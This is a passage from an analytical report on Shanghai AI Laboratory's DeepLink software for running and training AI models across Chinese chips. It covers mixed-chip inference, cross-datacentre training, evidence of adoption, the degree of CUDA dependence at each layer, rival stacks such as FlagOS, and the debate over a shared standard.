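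The two chips then have to share the key-value cache, the stored data about the prompt that the model uses for every new token. Chips from different makers may store this data differently. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes a transfer module that handles such differences between GPUs.

In April 2026, soon after the Shanghai laboratory presented its own mixed-inference system, 经济参考网 reported that DeepLink's platform for mixed training and inference uses a common communication protocol and scheduling algorithms to combine different chips. The article gives no speeds or chip combinations. Wang and colleagues give a clearer idea of the potential gain. They used Nvidia H100s for prefill and Nvidia H200s for decode in separate data centres, and their system's benefit-to-cost ratio was up to 37.5% higher than that of a system with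 one type of chip in one data centre. Because Nvidia makes both chips, the experiment did not test the software differences that DeepLink has to handle.

### Training across distant data centres

A DeepLink platform links supercomputing and AI computing centres and schedules work across them. Sending a whole job to a centre with free chips is much easier than training one model in several centres at once, which requires constantly exchanging data over long-distance links.

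*CrossPipe* (2025) found pipeline parallelism to be the most feasible approach to such training, and H2 also uses it to connect different chips. H2's 100-billion-parameter model illustrates why. Each stage passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a batch of eight million tokens sends about 131 gigabytes across each boundary between stages, and a similar amount returns in the backward pass. A 20-gigabit-per-second line needs about 52 seconds to carry 131 gigabytes one way. The cluster with four chip types took about 70 seconds per batch, so such a line could just about keep up if the transfers overlapped almost perfectly with computation.

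Tensor parallelism would be impractical over the same line because it would require two exchanges of that size in each of 96 layers. The forward pass alone would move about 25 terabytes and take nearly three hours.

Affordable links between data centres usually carry 10 to 100 gigabits per second, according to Wang and colleagues. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take longer than the computation. H2's experiments don't test these limits, because the chips in each cluster shared a fast RDMA network. In April 2026, 经济参考网 reported that the laboratory's plans for DeepLink included a wider cross-region computing network.

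## Who uses DeepLink, and does it reduce dependence on CUDA?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops DeepLink, is also its best-documented user. Chipmakers have adapted their products to parts of DeepLink, and a 2025 news item linked it to four outside computing platforms. But there is no documented case of an outside organisation running a particular model or service on it in production.

### Use inside the laboratory

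*Safactory* (2025), the laboratory's paper on a system for testing and training AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), gives the fullest account of DeepLink in use. It cites sources from as late as March 2026, so it is more recent than its date suggests. The laboratory runs its models on a cluster of Huawei Ascend machines. The researchers simulated how inference would run on different hardware and used the results to tune the service automatically. They report a cumulative 50% rise in throughput but don't name the models or describe the starting point, so the figure could reflect good tuning or a slow baseline.

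Other gains in the paper are unrelated to replacing CUDA. The agents practise in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that run on Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs. The researchers cut memory use by more than 80% and ran six times as many sandboxes in parallel by using containers and a Linux feature that stores identical pages of memory only once. The same technique would also work on a server with Nvidia chips.

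The researchers' account of DeepLink does not mention DIOPI or DIPU. The training experiment they time in detail used eight "GPUs" of an unnamed make, whereas Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs. The laboratory now uses the name DeepLink for more than an adapter, so a project that runs on DeepLink may not use the operator interface at all.

The same uncertainty applies to MinerU, the laboratory's document-reading tool. In February 2026 环球网 reported that two of the laboratory's teams, OpenDataLab and DeepLink, had worked with chipmakers to adapt it to 11 chip brands: Ascend, T-Head, MetaX, Hygon, Enflame, Moore Threads, Iluvatar, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Tecorigin and Biren. The report did not specify which DeepLink components the teams used, if any. Tecorigin said it had adapted more than 30 AI models to its chips, including MinerU, DeepSeek and Qwen, so at least some chipmakers probably did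 much of the work with their own software.

Qiao Yu, an assistant to the laboratory's director, told the state news agency Xinhua that the DeepLink computing platform, launched on 29 March 2026, already connected the country's main supercomputing and AI computing centres. Xinhua did not name any centre or user, or give a figure for the claimed gain in speed. The laboratory also announced plans to share computing power with national supercomputing centres, companies and universities for work such as drug discovery and high-energy physics. A centre that has joined the platform may still run each job on its chipmaker's own software, because scheduling a job doesn't require a common set of operators.

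### Chipmakers and partners

It is unclear which companies maintain a DIOPI library today. DIOPI's developers don't name the seven chips connected to it, and ditorch's table is weak evidence because ditorch can bypass DIOPI.

Joining DeepLink's partner programme commits a company to very little. Applicants must submit a form, a business licence, a logo and a product description, but proof of adaptation is optional. On the sample form, a chip company can tick a box to say its product doesn't work with the software yet, and a company that uses chips can tick "no adaptation needed". The form also has a question for chip users about how much Chinese computing power they have installed, in units of Nvidia A100s.

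Certification has three levels and requires more. Applicants list details such as the number of chips and models they have adapted, the size of the largest model and the most chips they have used for training. They must also get approval from DeepLink's staff before publicising any compatibility. The laboratory develops the software, sets the levels and issues the certificates itself, though it describes the programme as neutral. It doesn't list partners or certificate holders on the programme's page.

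Companies also contributed to the DeepLink team's 2026 white paper on supernodes, which link many chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. Contributing does not mean that a company uses DeepLink. MetaX, Iluvatar and Sunrise supplied data on chip architecture, Kiwimoore and Centec shared their experience with interconnects, and the model developer StepFun described what training requires.

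Public interest in the code is modest. On 23 December 2025, DeepLink's most popular GitHub repository, the data-transfer tool DLSlime, had 84 stars (user bookmarks). DIOPI had 76, the repository for DIPU and DICP had 73, and dlinfer had 68, up from 40 in the February figures on DeepLink's page. By comparison, vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, had nearly 48,300 stars in June 2025.

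Stars measure attention better than use, and engineers at chip companies have little reason to bookmark a tool their employer already requires. DIOPI also had 36 forks (copies that others can modify), which is a lot for a project with 76 stars and would be consistent with chipmakers' engineers working in their own copies. Still, outside developers don't seem to have adopted DeepLink in large numbers.

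### Outside organisations

The strongest lead to use outside the laboratory is a short PANews item, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain...* (2025), which cites the state-run Xinhua Finance. It describes DeepLink as "deeply integrated" into computing platforms at China Unicom, China Telecom, SenseTime and Yidian, but identifies no customer, model or workload on those platforms. It also reports that the laboratory connected data centres in Shanghai and Jinan, more than 1,500 kilometres apart, to train a model together.

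Two of those companies have since done prominent work by other means. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that China Telecom trained its 285-billion-parameter model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend chips. The training used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, so DIPU and ditorch can't have run it, because they work only with PyTorch.

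When SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B in November 2026, more than ten chipmakers had versions ready the same day. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, also in the Global Times, Chen (2026) credits the chipmakers for this and doesn't mention DeepLink. Other work on the companies' platforms may still use it.

Reports on two of the best-known Chinese efforts to use domestic chips also don't mention DeepLink. ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on such chips, and DeepSeek has written kernels for Huawei's Ascend 950. Chi and Xu covered both efforts, as did 吕倩 in Yicai's *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026). The omission is weak evidence that ByteDance doesn't use DeepLink, because journalists rarely list the software beneath a training run. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, because it tuned its code for one maker's chips.

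The performance figures for DeepLink come from the laboratory, and no outside group appears to have published a test of its speed or accuracy. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, called the laboratory's mixed-chip inference system a breakthrough, but it did so in a news report on the system's unveiling.

### CUDA dependence, layer by layer

DeepLink can help a program run without any Nvidia chip. How much of the credit belongs to DeepLink depends on the layer.

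| Layer | What DeepLink supplies | What others must still write | What still relies on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| User code | Common PyTorch calls and substitutes for `torch.cuda` functions | Little, if the program uses only standard PyTorch | Calls to CUDA libraries outside PyTorch |
| Operators | More than 300 declarations, with tests | All the kernels | The tests' reference results |
| Communication | Common PyTorch classes, and DiComm for links between makers | The library for each maker's own chips | Nothing from NCCL if the cluster has no Nvidia chips |
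| Hand-written kernels | DLCompiler, for kernels in Triton | Replacements for kernels in CUDA's C++ | The CUDA originals, until someone rewrites them |
| Compilers | DICP's connection to PyTorch | The chip's compiler, operator translations and code generator | Nothing in the Ascend and Enflame backends |

The change is most complete in user code, where PyTorch users add two import lines to use DeepLink. PyTorch's maintainers are now working on the same problem. In a recap of a June 2025 conference in Beijing, PyTorch (2025) describes `torch.accelerator`, a set of functions that work on any supported chip and arrived in version 2.6. Developers have to rewrite old CUDA calls to use these functions, whereas DIPU redirects the old calls automatically. But DIPU requires PyTorch 2.0, so its users can't use `torch.accelerator`.

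Operators still depend on the chipmaker: a maker with slow or faulty kernels will have slow or faulty kernels behind DIOPI too.

DeepLink's DiComm lets chips from different makers communicate, a feature that single chipmakers have less reason to build. Huawei, for example, needs fast links between its own Ascend chips but gains little from helping customers add Cambricon's. The H2 experiments are evidence that DiComm works on more than 1,000 chips.

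Hand-written kernels remain the weakest point. DLCompiler can help only with those written in Triton, and a kernel that compiles on a new chip may still run slowly.

DeepLink reduces dependence on CUDA mainly by making other companies' replacements easier to build, check and combine. Without DeepLink, PyTorch would still run on Ascend chips through Huawei's adapter, with Huawei's kernels and communication library. Users would lose a common interface, some debugging tools and the ability to train across several makers' chips. A small chipmaker without a PyTorch adapter of its own would lose much more.

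### Other ways around CUDA

The largest chipmakers increasingly work with PyTorch directly. By June 2025, Huawei's adapter supported more than 20 popular libraries, including vLLM, and Moore Threads had an adapter called torch_musa. At the Beijing conference, Huawei's engineers also described a simulated device that runs on an ordinary CPU. PyTorch's developers can use it to check whether a change would break support for outside chips before they accept it.

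Cambricon is trying to improve PyTorch's main code for all chipmakers. In September 2026 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, at the highest membership level, with seats on its governing board and technical council. According to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Cambricon's Wei Li was to present work at the PyTorch Foundation's Shanghai conference on the parts of PyTorch meant to work the same way on all chips. DIPU works around weaknesses in those parts from outside the main code. Fixes in the main code would last longer, and other chipmakers could use them without adopting a Chinese standard.

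Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head have also opened the software beneath the framework, Huawei with CANN in 2025 and T-Head with SAIL in 2026. The Next Web reports that Alibaba has shipped 560,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips to more than 400 customers. But each stack still supports only one company's chips, so a customer who moves from CUDA to SAIL gains little freedom to switch again.

Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, which is software for serving trained models. Hu Ting, a Huawei inference specialist, compared the mechanism to a universal socket because other makers' chips can also connect through it. It competes with dlinfer, and vLLM already has far more users.

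DeepLink's closest rival is FlagOS, a software stack from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. It also includes a communication library for mixed chips, FlagCX. The main difference is that DeepLink's DIOPI gives each chipmaker a list of operators to implement, while FlagOS's library, FlagGems, supplies the kernels in Triton, and a compiler called FlagTree translates them for each chip. That can save a chipmaker far more work, provided the compiled kernels are fast enough.

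Chi and Xu report that FlagOS connects 21 chipmakers and 35 chips, and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. These figures come from state media and don't measure how fast the models run, but 35 chips is well above DIOPI's seven.

DeepLink also has commercial competitors in mixed-chip inference. 新智元's *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍* (2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Hygon and the software company Qingcheng. Hygon chips process the prompts, and high-end cards, evidently from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, generate the answers. The companies claim at least three times the performance of an all-high-end system for the same money. The design gets more out of a limited supply of Nvidia chips, but it still needs CUDA to generate the answers. Mixing chips reduces dependence on Nvidia only if the other chips can eventually handle both stages.

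### The case for a shared standard

The main argument for a neutral standard is that it would reduce repeated work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has found that closed chip architectures and software make it costly for companies to move models between platforms. More than ten chipmakers, for example, each adapted the same model, SenseNova Loop-9B, and they will have to do much of that work again for the next one. Chen notes that support on the day of release is "not plug-and-play", because each chip still needs its own optimisation of operators, memory and parallel computing.

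A standard also lets buyers change supplier, which matters more when supply is uncertain. On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for some transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and domestic suppliers can run short too. A company that has tuned everything for Ascend depends on Huawei much as it once depended on Nvidia. If its model ran on three makers' chips, it could bargain with all of them.

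One reason to want a research laboratory in charge is that Huawei's competitors may hesitate to build on software that Huawei controls. Wang Hui, who leads DeepLink, argues that Chinese companies' efforts are scattered and need a common technical base. Wang has an interest in promoting that view, but the number of incompatible software stacks supports it.

### The case against it

Critics can argue that software performs best when tuned for one chip. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. With prompts averaging 98,400 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek's attention kernel reached 425 trillion operations per second, about 98.5% of the chip's peak. In *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute said that simply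 porting code makes poor use of a chip.

The money involved explains why large companies do this. Chi and Xu report that one Ascend card earned DeepSeek roughly 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. On 10,000 such cards, a 10% increase in speed would be worth

118 × 10,000 × 0.10 × 24 ≈ 2.8 million yuan a day,

or about $420,000, if customers bought all the extra output. On eight cards it would be worth about 2,300 yuan a day, which would hardly pay for a team of kernel engineers. Chip-specific tuning makes sense for DeepSeek, and a portable interface makes more sense for a university group or a tool like MinerU.

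Supporters of a standard can also point out that a common interface still allows tuning, since a chipmaker can put a kernel that runs at 98.5% of peak behind a standard operator. This is harder when the standard lacks the needed operator, as can happen with a new form of attention. A list of operators also can't provide the gains that come from changing the whole system. MiniMax, for example, designed its M4 model around limited chip memory. It cut the key-value cache for each token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of the cache to solid-state drives. China Telecom and Huawei raised throughput by 15 to 30% by changing their model's architecture to suit Ascend's strengths and modifying the training software.

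Zhong thinks the two approaches can work together. Shared high-level interfaces, compilers and inference frameworks could make it easier to move models between Chinese chips, even though each chip needs its own optimisation underneath. This seems right, and it favours larger operators like dlinfer's over DIOPI's small ones, because larger operators leave chipmakers more room to tune.

Keeping up with PyTorch is a harder problem. DeepLink's guide still ties DIPU to PyTorch 2.0. If a standard falls behind the framework, its users must choose between portability and new features, and most will choose the features. ditorch avoids this by relying on chipmakers' own adapters, but then the chipmakers do the updating and DIOPI is no longer the common layer. That leaves a thin interface, and `torch.accelerator` could take over much of it.

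Large chipmakers can also connect their chips to PyTorch directly, as Huawei and Cambricon do. Smaller ones may lack the engineers to do this, and DeepLink's shared code saved them work when PyTorch offered less support for outside chips. That advantage shrinks as Cambricon and others improve PyTorch's main code, which anyone can use for free.

A neutral group still has an advantage in work that involves several chipmakers, such as comparing their chips fairly and connecting one company's chips to another's. But the Beijing Academy can claim the same neutrality, and with two proposed standards, a chipmaker must support both or choose one. DIOPI saves work only if chipmakers and framework developers agree to use it, and more chipmakers now appear to support FlagOS.
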